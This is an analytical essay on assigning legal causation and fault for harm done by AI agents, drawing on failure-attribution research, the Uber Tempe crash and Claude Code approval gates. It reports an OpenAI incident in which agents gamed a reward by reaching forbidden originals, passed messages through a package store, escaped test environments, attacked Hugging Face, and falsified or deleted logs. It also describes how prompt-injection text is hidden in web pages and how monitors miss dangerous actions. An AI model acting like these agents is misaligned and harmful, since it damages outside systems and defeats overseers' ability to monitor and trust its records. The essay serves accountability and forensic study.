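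OpenAI reviewed its training runs and found cases in which a model had been rewarded for breaking the rules of its environment. In one, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. This kind of probing became more common during one of the runs that produced the research model. OpenAI also found that the more serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents increased during training.

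This explanation of the agents' behaviour is plausible but the hardest to prove. A trend within a training run does not show what the model would have done without those rewards. OpenAI writes only that the reinforcement ["may have contributed"]. To get stronger evidence, somebody would have to train a comparable model without the rewarded cases and give it the same test. Comparing the research model with GPT-5.6 Sol would be a weak substitute because the two differ in many other ways.

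OpenAI has published one experiment that comes closer to a but-for test. After the incident, it measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task, with and without the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary results, adding these safeguards could cut the rate by more than 99%. By the formula for the probability of causation, the chance that an agent attacked because the safeguards were missing is then more than 99%. But this figure applies to a single agent. Among 700 attackers, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven, and the attack depended on a few discoveries that the others copied. Those seven might have achieved very little, or one of them might have found the credentials anyway.

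### The missed warnings

The evidence that OpenAI missed warnings is much firmer. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and noticed that the agents were using the package store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July heavy use by agents knocked the store offline. The next day responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it, and OpenAI began repairs. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

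According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the board or did not see its significance, although others at the company had known about it since May.

The evidence for this consists of dated alerts and human decisions, so establishing it doesn't require interpreting a model's reasoning. OpenAI reported this evidence against its own interest, and concedes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The danger was also known outside the company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in May METR had published 44 incidents from OpenAI and three other developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments.

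Whether missing the warnings caused the attack depends on what OpenAI should have done about them. If it should have kept ExploitGym switched off until it understood the message board, but-for causation is about as clear as it can be, because the runs that attacked Hugging Face would not have started on 7 July. If reasonable care required only repairs to the store, causation fails, because OpenAI did make repairs and the agents got around them. The dispute would therefore be mostly about breach, meaning whether a careful developer would have paused ExploitGym. OpenAI could argue that notes in a package store looked like a curiosity at the time, but its own staff had already seen agents reach the internet without permission.

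OpenAI has also given claimants an argument about monitoring. It says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had used similar monitoring on its internal coding agents before July, so the precaution was probably available. But an alert would have prevented the breach only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June the test continued even though an alert had reached the right people.

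Schneier asks why the authorities are not charging OpenAI under the main American computer-crime statute. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack, which would complicate a prosecution but not a negligence claim, because negligence does not require intent.

### Records that the agent cannot change

The incident is a rough test of where to keep logs. Many agents edited or deleted logs in their own environments, but Wijk and colleagues found that this did not affect the traces, because OpenAI recorded those separately. A deployer that had kept only the local logs would have lost its evidence.

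The false entries show that a trace stored out of the agent's reach can still contain a false result if the agent can interfere with what goes into it. The systems that receive an agent's actions should therefore keep records too, using credentials that the agent does not hold. In the bakery's case, the bank's record of the payment would reveal that the trace gave the wrong account number. Hugging Face used the same kind of check when it compared the agents' logs with its own. Each system should also record the time of every action as it happens, which takes little effort, because the times can be impractical to restore afterwards, as OpenAI found.

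There are hardly any standards for this work. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) present what they describe as the first empirical forensic study of a personal AI assistant, OpenClaw. They examined its code and identified the traces it leaves at different stages of its work. They observe that little is known about how to reconstruct an agent's actions, even though investigators are likely to meet such agents often.

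### Access for outside investigators

Using only the evidence on its own side, Hugging Face established in great detail what the agents had done to it, but it could not identify their developer and thought their motive was to steal solutions. The outside team corrected that account because it could read the agents' reasoning. It found the falsified entries only after OpenAI had provided a nearly complete set of traces.

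The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete traces, interview staff and search the training data. For the deepest investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. At OpenAI, the investigators got the traces and interviews but could not run the research model, which OpenAI had shut down and restricted even from its own researchers. So they could not do a replay, which means running an agent again from a recorded point, perhaps with one condition changed, to see whether the harm recurs. A replay without the message board, or with a solvable task, could have tested whether those conditions contributed to the harm, which is now only inferred. OpenAI had good security reasons to restrict the model, but it kept a copy in restricted storage, so a supervised replay may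 still be possible.

The investigators were at OpenAI by invitation. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried a harsh process might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. They write that these concerns influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not need to worry about being invited back.

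## Experiments in finding the step that caused a failure

The investigators at OpenAI could not run the research model again, so they had to infer what had triggered its agents' actions. Researchers studying smaller failures have measured how often a person or a language model can identify the step that caused a failure by reading the trace of the run, and some have checked the answers by replaying the run. An expert witness who reads a trace for a court performs the same task, so the error rates are a reason for caution about such testimony.

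### The Who&When study

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the standard test in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which agents with different jobs take turns on one task. One agent might search the web and another might write code. An algorithm assembled all of these systems except Magentic-One, which people designed by hand.

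Three experts divided up the runs. For each run, they named the agent most responsible, the step where it went wrong and the reason. They marked 15 to 30% of their labels as uncertain, discussed those until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. The process took about 84 hours, partly because the experts had to open the websites an agent had visited to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

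The team then tested three ways of having OpenAI's GPT-4o analyze the traces. It read the whole trace at once, went through it step by step and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly narrowed the trace to the half that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole trace at once was best for naming the agent, with 53.5% correct. Going step by step was best for naming the exact step, with only 14.2% correct. On the algorithm-assembled teams, reading the whole trace at once found the right step about 13% of the time, compared with 19% for random guessing. On runs of more than 90 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

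### Where accuracy stands

Newer methods do much better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists a September 2025 method that identified the exact step in 36.2% of cases. The best recent result on all 184 runs is in *DeFA* (2026), which reports identifying the correct step in 52.7% of runs and the correct agent in 72.3%. Its method first maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then has a model trace how an error spread along those links. Most of the gain seems to come from this procedure, because the same model reached only 17.9% when it read the whole trace without it.

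The step that caused a failure is still hard to find in long runs. DeFA's accuracy fell to 17.2% on runs of 33 to 130 steps. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) present *BLADE*, a method that checks how each agent used what it received from another. Its accuracy was 54.0% on the algorithm-assembled teams but 31.0% on Magentic-One, whose runs are longer.

Many wrong answers are close to the right step. DeFA's answer was within three steps of the labelled one in 71.7% of runs, and *SIRCA* (2026) finds that other methods tend to confuse the step that introduced an error with neighbouring steps that passed it on. This may not matter to an engineer looking for a bug, but it can matter in a lawsuit because the neighbouring step may belong to a different company's software.

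DeFA also scored 80.3% on 300 runs from a newer collection, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), each of the collection's 12,326 failures was made by planting one error in a successful run and keeping the case only if the run then failed. Planting the error makes the correct label much more certain, but it can leave detectable traces. Xu and Gao (2026) show in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that, for two of the agent systems, a simple word-counting program found 95 to 100% of the planted errors using the agent's reasoning at each step separately. In *RecordRoute* (2026), a rule that always picks the last step scored 49.38%. A high score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a method would find the cause of a real accident.

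Human experts' labels are also an uncertain standard. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three screened experts independently labeled 289 failed runs and disagreed about the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another might accept an attempt to solve the problem with code. The paper concludes that many failures have several reasonable explanations, and that earlier tests marked models wrong for giving a defensible one. If so, experts on opposite sides of a lawsuit could honestly blame different steps of the same trace.

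### The decisive error and the but-for test

Zhang and colleagues base the Who&When labels on a thought experiment. They imagine replacing a mistaken action in a failed run with a correct one, leaving everything before it unchanged and adjusting the later steps accordingly. If the task would then succeed, they call the mistake a decisive error. When a run contains several decisive errors, they label the earliest.

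*DeFA* gives an example in which agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten rankings. At step 12, one agent fetched a ranking with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings and left that film out, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. Step 16 is labelled as the cause of the failure, because the ranking fetched at step 12 was right and step 19 only repeated the mistake.

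This definition resembles the but-for test, except that a court does not need to choose the earliest cause. The definition also involves adjusting the later steps "to ensure correctness", whereas a court asks what would actually have happened, and an agent corrected at one step may still make a mistake at the next.

The bigger difference is that Zhang and colleagues correct an agent's action, while a court imagines that the defendant had taken reasonable care and leaves everything else unchanged. At the bakery, the agent's edit to the supplier's bank details was a decisive error, because the money would have arrived with the old account number. That does not prove the claim against the software firm, which was allegedly careless in omitting an approval gate. No step in the trace corresponds to that omission, and correcting the account number does not show whether a bookkeeper at a gate would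 have noticed the wrong one. Conversely, if the firm had told the agent to trust whatever appears on a supplier's website, the agent might have followed its instructions perfectly, and the firm's carelessness would still have caused the loss.

Some failures contain no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined 596 failed customer-service runs. Replay identified an action that put the goal out of reach in only 66 of them (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have finished the job. By convention, the point where it stopped is then labeled as the decisive step, which helps explain why always naming the last step was right 67 to 96% of the time in their tests.

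Labelling rules can also include judgments about fault. *CoLFA* (2026) describes a rule for a benchmark called LongRCA under which, if one agent's instruction to another already contains the decisive error, the label goes to the instruction rather than to the agent that obeyed it. The prompt in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tells a model to prefer the first step where the agent "had enough reasonable information to proceed correctly", which is close to a legal test for breach. An expert who relied on such a tool would give the court a single answer on breach and causation, which the court has to decide separately.

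### How replay works

Replay turns the thought experiment into a real one. Suppose the bakery's expert suspects that one passage on the supplier's web page misled the agent. The expert would proceed as follows:

1. Rebuild the situation just before the agent read the page, with test copies of the mailbox, the supplier records and the payment software. Repeat the recorded actions and check that each one gives the recorded result.
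2. Hold everything else constant: the model version and its settings, the instructions, and the recorded results of earlier tool calls. If the model accepts a seed, a number that determines its random choices, use the same list of seeds for both versions of the page.
3. Change one thing, here by deleting the passage.
4. Run the agent many times with each version and count the wrong payments.

The runs with the original page are essential because an agent may behave differently on a second attempt even if nothing has changed. Canale and Soulis (2026) measured this in *ReplayRCA*, using a simulated back office for an online shop. They took 62 failed runs and had other models propose one replacement action for each. They then restored the exact earlier state, made the replacement and let the original agent finish the job five times. They compared the results with a "placebo", in which the agent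 repeated its original action and then carried on. The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. But when the agent repeated its original action at a randomly chosen step, it still succeeded 27.7% of the time, and without the placebo the researchers would have credited those recoveries to the corrections.

One of their runs shows why searching for a single cause can mislead. The agent took 44 steps to handle a complaint about late deliveries and failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Rewriting the email at step 43 led to success in all five attempts, compared with one in five for the placebo. Looking up an order at step 34 led to success in three out of five, compared with none for the placebo. Five attempts are too few for precise figures, but either change seems able to prevent the failure.

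Replay can also check the judgment of experts who have only read the trace. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted a coding agent from many points in 47 failed runs, about 331 times per run, to see where its chance of success fell. They also had four language models read the traces and mark the first mistake. The agent's chance of success did not fall at 66% of the steps the models marked. A human annotator with a software background did little better, with no fall at five of the ten steps tested. This annotator and another language model, working from the same pages, agreed in only 15 of 30 failed runs.

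Shen and colleagues usually tested these steps with 16 restarts on each side, so they may have missed small effects. Still, the two newest models also found a "mistake" in eight of ten runs that had succeeded. A step that looks wrong in a trace may have done no harm, so an expert's opinion that it caused the loss deserves limited weight until somebody tests that step.

### A worked example

Suppose the bakery's agent pays the wrong account in 60 of 100 replays with the original web page, and in 15 of 100 with the passage removed. The formula for the probability of causation gives:

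(60 − 15) ÷ 60 = 75%

If nothing else distinguishes the bakery's payment, that is enough to meet the "more likely than not" standard. The 15 wrong payments made without the passage must have had another cause, such as the model miscopying a digit.

More replays give a more precise estimate. With 100 replays of each version, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 85%, entirely above one half. With 20 of each and the same proportions, it would run from about 25% to 92%, and the other side could fairly call the test inconclusive.

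The expert must also decide what to replace the passage with. If a fraudster altered the page, the proper comparison is the original page, with the supplier's true account number. Leaving the space blank might make the agent look elsewhere and produce a different error rate.

The 75% figure, even if precise, measures only the passage's effect and does not show that anyone was careless. To test the claim against the software firm, the expert must leave the passage in and add the precaution that the firm omitted. Suppose the precaution is an instruction never to take bank details from a website, and adding it reduces wrong payments from 60 to 40. The probability that the omission caused the harm is then (60 − 40) ÷ 60, or 33%. The claim based on that omission fails because 33% is below the 50% threshold, although the figure for the passage is well above it. An approval gate might prevent far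 more of the wrong payments, but rerunning the model cannot show how a tired bookkeeper would have responded to a request for approval.

The same caution applies to a claim that the firm should have used a second AI model as a monitor. Canale and Soulis tested four models as monitors under two conditions. In one, the model studied the whole run, knowing that it had failed. In the other, it watched the run unfold and could intervene once, before an irreversible action. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45 points with hindsight but by only 31 when watching live. The other three models showed no clear difference between the two conditions. So an expert who finds the mistake afterwards has not proved that a monitor would have caught it in time.

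### What defeats replay

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program usually picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the program always picks the most likely token, but a hosted model may give different answers to the same input. Computers round decimals, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Providers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can determine which one the program picks, and everything the agent does next builds on that choice.

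Shen and colleagues had their agent attempt 150 coding tasks eight times each under identical settings, with temperature above zero. It always succeeded on 77, always failed on 28, and had mixed results on the other 45. Replay still works when outcomes vary like this, but it takes more runs to find the rates. Rare failures are a more serious problem. If an agent makes a certain mistake once in a thousand runs, a hundred replays will probably not reproduce it, and the formula cannot be applied to zero failures. Canale and Soulis avoided this by keeping only failures that recurred reliably, but a claimant has to work with whatever failure caused the loss.

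*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) proposes a smaller test that holds the earlier part of a run fixed, edits only what the model sees at one decision, and compares repeated samples of its next action. It takes less computation than a full rerun, in which later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons. At the bakery, this test could show whether the passage led the agent to edit the supplier's record, but not whether the money would have been misdirected anyway.

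The model may also no longer be available, because developers retire hosted models. A successor may behave differently on the step in dispute. Shen and colleagues used models with downloadable weights, which anyone can keep and run unchanged. A deployer that rents a hosted model depends on the developer to preserve a copy, as OpenAI did with its research model.

Investigators often cannot rerun an agent on live services. Each rerun could send another $8,000 to the wrong account, and the mailbox has received new messages since the original run. Investigators can feed the agent recorded responses instead, but only until it does something new. With the passage removed, the agent may open a page it didn't open in the original run, so there is no recorded response to give it. Somebody must then simulate one, and the other side can dispute the simulation. Even in sealed software environments with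 no network connection, Shen and colleagues could exactly rebuild only 70 of 94 runs, because the others produced values that changed each time. They replaced those 24 with different runs, but a claimant cannot replace the run that caused the harm.

### Problems peculiar to browsing

Failures are also harder to trace when an agent browses the web, because investigators may not be able to recover the page it saw. The page may have changed by the time they open it, and a fraudster who altered the page has a strong motive to restore the original text after receiving the money. Many sites also tailor pages to the visitor's location, device or account, so a copy from a public archive may differ from what the agent received.

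A third party can plant instructions in a web page that only an agent is likely to read, an attack known as prompt injection. The text may be white on a white background, or sit in a part of the page's code that browsers do not display. The site may also show it only to visitors that look like agents. The best evidence is therefore an exact copy of what the agent's software passed to the model, whether that was extracted text or a screenshot. With that copy, an expert can remove the planted text and replay the decision.

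A website's own logs may not show that an agent visited, and this problem gave rise to *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. According to the appeal court's opinion, quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. SCC Online (2026) reports that Perplexity chose not to send a "user-agent string" showing that an AI agent was active, although sending one would have let Amazon block the agent.

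Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal computer-crime statute and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems while the case continued, but the order never took effect because of the appeal. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, set the order aside on 4 August. It reasoned that the assistant is "a tool, not a person" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2026), so the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers. Amazon asked for a rehearing by the full court. The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The appeal concerned only the temporary order, and the lawsuit went back to the district court.

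The ruling interprets "access" in a computer-crime statute and does not decide who pays when a shopping agent buys the wrong thing. JOLT Digest points out that the reasoning also depended on this agent operating through the user's own browser, while the industry is moving agents onto providers' servers. The case shows that a shop's log may attribute every click to the customer. Proving whether the customer or the agent placed an order may then require records held by the user or the agent's provider.

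### What a trace must contain

Canale and Soulis could restore their runs because they had stored every observation and could regenerate the starting state. Many ordinary logs keep only the conversation and the final action. To make replay possible, a deployer would need to keep:

- the exact model version, its settings and any random seed, along with the versions of the agent program and its tools;
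- everything the model received at each step, including hidden instructions from the developer or deployer, tool descriptions, stored memories and any summary that replaced earlier text;
- everything the model produced, including tool calls and whatever written reasoning is available;
- the full result of each tool call, including error messages and exact copies of web pages or screenshots;
- the state of the relevant files and databases at the start, and each change to them afterwards;
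- the permissions the agent held, and for each approval gate, what the person saw and answered;
- the time of each action and whether the user or the agent took it.

As the OpenAI incident showed, the deployer must also keep all this out of the agent's reach. Such a trace will often contain customers' emails and bank details, so a deployer may have good privacy reasons to delete it quickly. But the bakery heard about its missing payment a week later, and a firm that deletes its traces every night could not have replayed the run by then.

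## Human approval: the Uber crash in Tempe and the permission prompts of coding agents

Replaying an agent's run cannot show whether a person would have stopped it. That depends on how well people supervise automated systems. One of the best-documented failures of supervision occurred on the night of 18 March 2018, when a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

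The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, had the car's sensor data, video of Vasquez's face and the records of a streaming service. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses this evidence to reconstruct the last six seconds before the crash to within fractions of a second.

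### Why the car did not brake

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detects her, about 350 feet ahead |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Software assumes she is stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating with unknown object | Software places her outside the car's path |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her |
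| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; software holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The sensors worked, but the software could not predict where Herzberg was going. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road. Uber had also not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

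Uber deliberately added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. In an emergency, the software waited so that it could check the hazard or the driver could take over, but it did not alert the driver when the pause began. After the pause, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then braking could not prevent it, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

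The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled this whenever Uber's software was driving, because both systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, and its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the pedestrian feature was designed for speeds up to 43 mph, which the car was slightly exceeding. However, a British research centre got broadly similar results when it recreated the crash with a real car and a dummy.

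### The driver and her employer

A television show was streaming on Vasquez's phone for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

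The dashboard video alone would have suggested otherwise, because Herzberg becomes visible in it only about two seconds before the impact. Four nights later, a police officer drove the same car slowly along the road and could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet away. A recording can therefore show less than a person at the scene could have seen.

Vasquez first told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her log unusual events, but its data showed no interaction at the time. Her lawyers later said that she had been reading a work messaging program on a second phone while the show played on the passenger seat, according to Newsday (2023). The inward-facing camera recorded the direction of her gaze but not what she was looking at. Whether she was watching the show or reading work messages, she was not watching the road,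 so the dispute hardly affects causation. It could affect Uber's share of the fault, since in her lawyers' version she was distracted by her employer's own software.

The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of safeguards against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times. The agency also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

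Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Its managers rarely reviewed the video of drivers, although reviews between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. Uber fired nine of them and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anybody had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash.

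These facts would be strong evidence of breach, because Uber knew that drivers used their phones and could easily have checked. Causation is less certain. A second person might have shouted a warning or discouraged the streaming, but might also have been looking at a laptop. A video review would have mattered only if Vasquez had used her phone on an earlier shift and somebody had picked that footage. There is much better evidence that disabling the Volvo brakes made a difference, because engineers could test them.

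### Who faced legal consequences

Eleven days after the crash, *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (Vanian, 2018) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether Uber's carelessness caused her death. If the family had sued, federal law would have kept the NTSB's report out of evidence, so they would have needed their own experts to prove much of what it contains.

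Polk, the chief prosecutor of another Arizona county, reviewed the criminal case because the local office had previously worked with Uber. Polk found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, without giving reasons (Polk, 2019). Polk also recommended an expert analysis of what the driver would or should have seen, because the video of the crash was probably misleading.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a comment in a law journal, recounts that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday reports that her lawyer argued a crash was bound to happen eventually with only one employee in the car. The prosecutor answered that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

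Madeleine Clare Elish offers an explanation for such outcomes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology, even if that person had little control over what the system did. For example, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, headlines blamed the operators, although their control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level.

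Elish also discusses the Tempe crash, but she wrote before the NTSB had finished its investigation and was concerned with public blame rather than legal liability. Later events partly support her argument. Within days of the crash, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, and prosecutors charged only Vasquez.

But Elish defines a moral crumple zone as blame misattributed to someone with limited control, and Vasquez could see the road clearly and could brake. The Three Mile Island operators lacked information that Vasquez could have had by looking up. One question in the law-journal comment is whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but an attentive driver would not have needed to. Elish's argument is more persuasive about Uber, which gave one person a monitoring task that people are known to do badly and then hardly checked on her. Vasquez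 and Uber both deserved blame, and negligence law can hold both responsible, as a Florida jury did when it divided fault between a driver and Tesla.

### Kinds of approval gate

Vasquez was a human in the loop, but the car kept going unless she acted. A coding agent that asks for permission waits for an answer. Inattention should therefore do less harm with a permission prompt, unless the approver gets into the habit of clicking "yes".

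The simplest gate requires approval for every action that could change something. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before each file change and each shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. An accounting agent with such a gate would ask the bakery's bookkeeper to approve every payment and every edit to a record.

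A deployer can instead require approval only for risky actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a newer mode in which the agent can search files and edit those in its own project without asking. A second AI model checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't influence its decision. Because this model replaces the human approver, an action can run without any person seeing the request.

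An agent can still be set to ask a person when certain events occur. Claude Code stops and asks the user after the checking model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. An accounting agent might do the same before making a payment above a set amount or to a bank account that changed that day.

Reviewing actions afterward takes less effort and suits actions that can be undone. Auto mode leaves edits to project files unchecked partly because programmers can inspect and reverse them later. Later review would not have saved PocketOS's database from an immediate deletion, and it would help the bakery only if the bank could still recall the money.

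### What people do with permission prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The company's earlier post reported 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command.

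Experience makes people more willing to let the agent run. The Decoder reports, from another Anthropic study, that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News adds that this share passes 40% by a user's 750th session, while interruptions rise from about 5% to 9% of turns. Experienced users seem to stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble, which was Vasquez's job. The interruption rate doesn't measure what share of problems they catch.

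A 97% approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless either. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97. Researchers can measure vigilance only by including requests they know to be dangerous.

Anthropic commissioned such an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's checking model blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

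The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose company's database is at stake. Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product. But the gap is very large, and the fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect if repeated prompts wear down attention. The result is a reasonable estimate for routine prompts in a long coding session, but it is much less informative about a bookkeeper who approves three payments a day.

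Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A claimant would be wrong to put these figures into the formula for the probability of causation, which would give (6.3 − 2.4) ÷ 6.3, or 62%. The figures are shares of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions, and people who choose auto mode may do different work.

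Careful human review can still be better than an automatic check. In an earlier test, Anthropic's checking model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Usually it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What a gate can prove

An approval gate can help establish who knew what, and when. Suppose the accounting agent had asked the bookkeeper to approve the $8,000 payment. If the screen showed that the supplier's bank details had changed two minutes earlier, the bookkeeper had notice of the danger. If it showed only "Run payment tool?", the bookkeeper knew almost nothing. The deployer must therefore keep the exact text of the request as well as the answer. This record proves what the screen showed and what the bookkeeper clicked,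 but not what the bookkeeper read. An approval within half a second would suggest that the bookkeeper read nothing.

Gates are also evidence of what care was feasible. A software firm that asks for approval before deleting an invoice will struggle to argue that it could not have asked before changing a bank account. Uber had used two people per car only months before the crash. Afterward it moved its own radars to another frequency and kept Volvo's emergency braking on, so the technical conflict could be solved. A court would still have to decide whether a reasonable company would have solved it before testing on public roads.

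Knowing about a particular danger strengthens the case for a gate. Anthropic's log of its agents' misbehaviour includes an agent that hit a login error and began searching through files for other access tokens, much as PocketOS's agent did. Auto mode is designed to block that search. This shows that developers can identify the behaviour and build a check against it, although PocketOS was using Cursor rather than Claude Code and may not have had this particular check available.

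Third, a gate moves blame towards the approver. If the bookkeeper had clicked "approve", the software firm would argue that the bakery caused its own loss, or at least that the bakery's compensation should be reduced. That may be fair if the request was clear and such requests were rare, but it is much less fair if the firm sent 80 vague requests that day and knew from its own data that customers approve nearly all of them. In that case, a careless click is a foreseeable result of the design and would not normally excuse the firm.

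### The gate that would have been waved through

The same data create a problem for a claimant who complains that there was no gate. Suppose the bakery proves that a reasonable firm would have asked for approval, but reviewers refuse only 30% of such payments. Of 100 misdirected payments, all 100 go out without a gate and 70 still go out with one. The probability that the missing gate caused the loss is:

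(100 − 70) ÷ 100 = 30%

When an action is known to be harmful, the probability of causation is the share of such actions that reviewers would have stopped. If that share is 30%, the bakery loses on causation even though the firm was careless. At the 13.6% found in Anthropic's experiment, the bakery would lose by a wide margin.

The bakery can reply that the firm's duty was to install a gate that worked. The court should then imagine a well-designed gate rather than the most basic one. It might interrupt only when bank details have changed, show the old and new account numbers together, and block further action until the bookkeeper confirms that the supplier has verified the change by phone. Responding to that prompt is a different task from clicking through a stream of shell commands, so 30% might badly underestimate the gate's effect.

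Some evidence suggests that the design of the approval step matters. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. However, people often reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, so the difference does not measure how well they detect danger. Even at the start of a session, when the testers had seen few prompts, they caught only 17% of the dangerous commands. The bakery would need to test its proposed gate with realistic invoices and people who do this work.

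The bakery could also argue that an automatic check would probably have prevented the loss, since a model that blocks 89% of harmful actions is far above the 50% threshold. But blocking one action may not prevent the loss, because the agent may find another way to do the same damage. The bakery would also have to prove that reasonable care required such a check when the payment went out, and that the check works on payments as well as shell commands.

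Evidence about the actual approver can matter more than any average. If the bookkeeper had phoned suppliers about every previous change of bank details, the court could find that the bookkeeper would probably have phoned about this one too. The software firm's argument would be stronger if the bookkeeper had approved three similar changes that month without checking.

If the approver would have been the software firm's own employee, however, English law does not let the firm argue that its carelessness made no difference because the employee would have carelessly approved the payment anyway. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a case about a doctor who failed to attend a child, the House of Lords accepted that a defendant cannot escape liability by relying on a further breach that it would have committed. The firm could still argue that even a careful employee would have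 approved the payment, for instance because the forged page was so convincing.

A deployer that uses the "waved through" argument weakens its defence in other cases. If its prompts stop almost nothing, it cannot easily argue that the next customer made an informed decision by clicking "approve".

The bakery can also reply that an approval gate would have recorded the request and the answer, so the parties would know whether the new account number had reached a person before the money was sent. This does not prove that the person would have refused, so a claim with a 30% probability of causation still fails under the ordinary rule. But some courts shift the burden of proof to the defendant when the missing precaution is the reason nobody can tell what happened.

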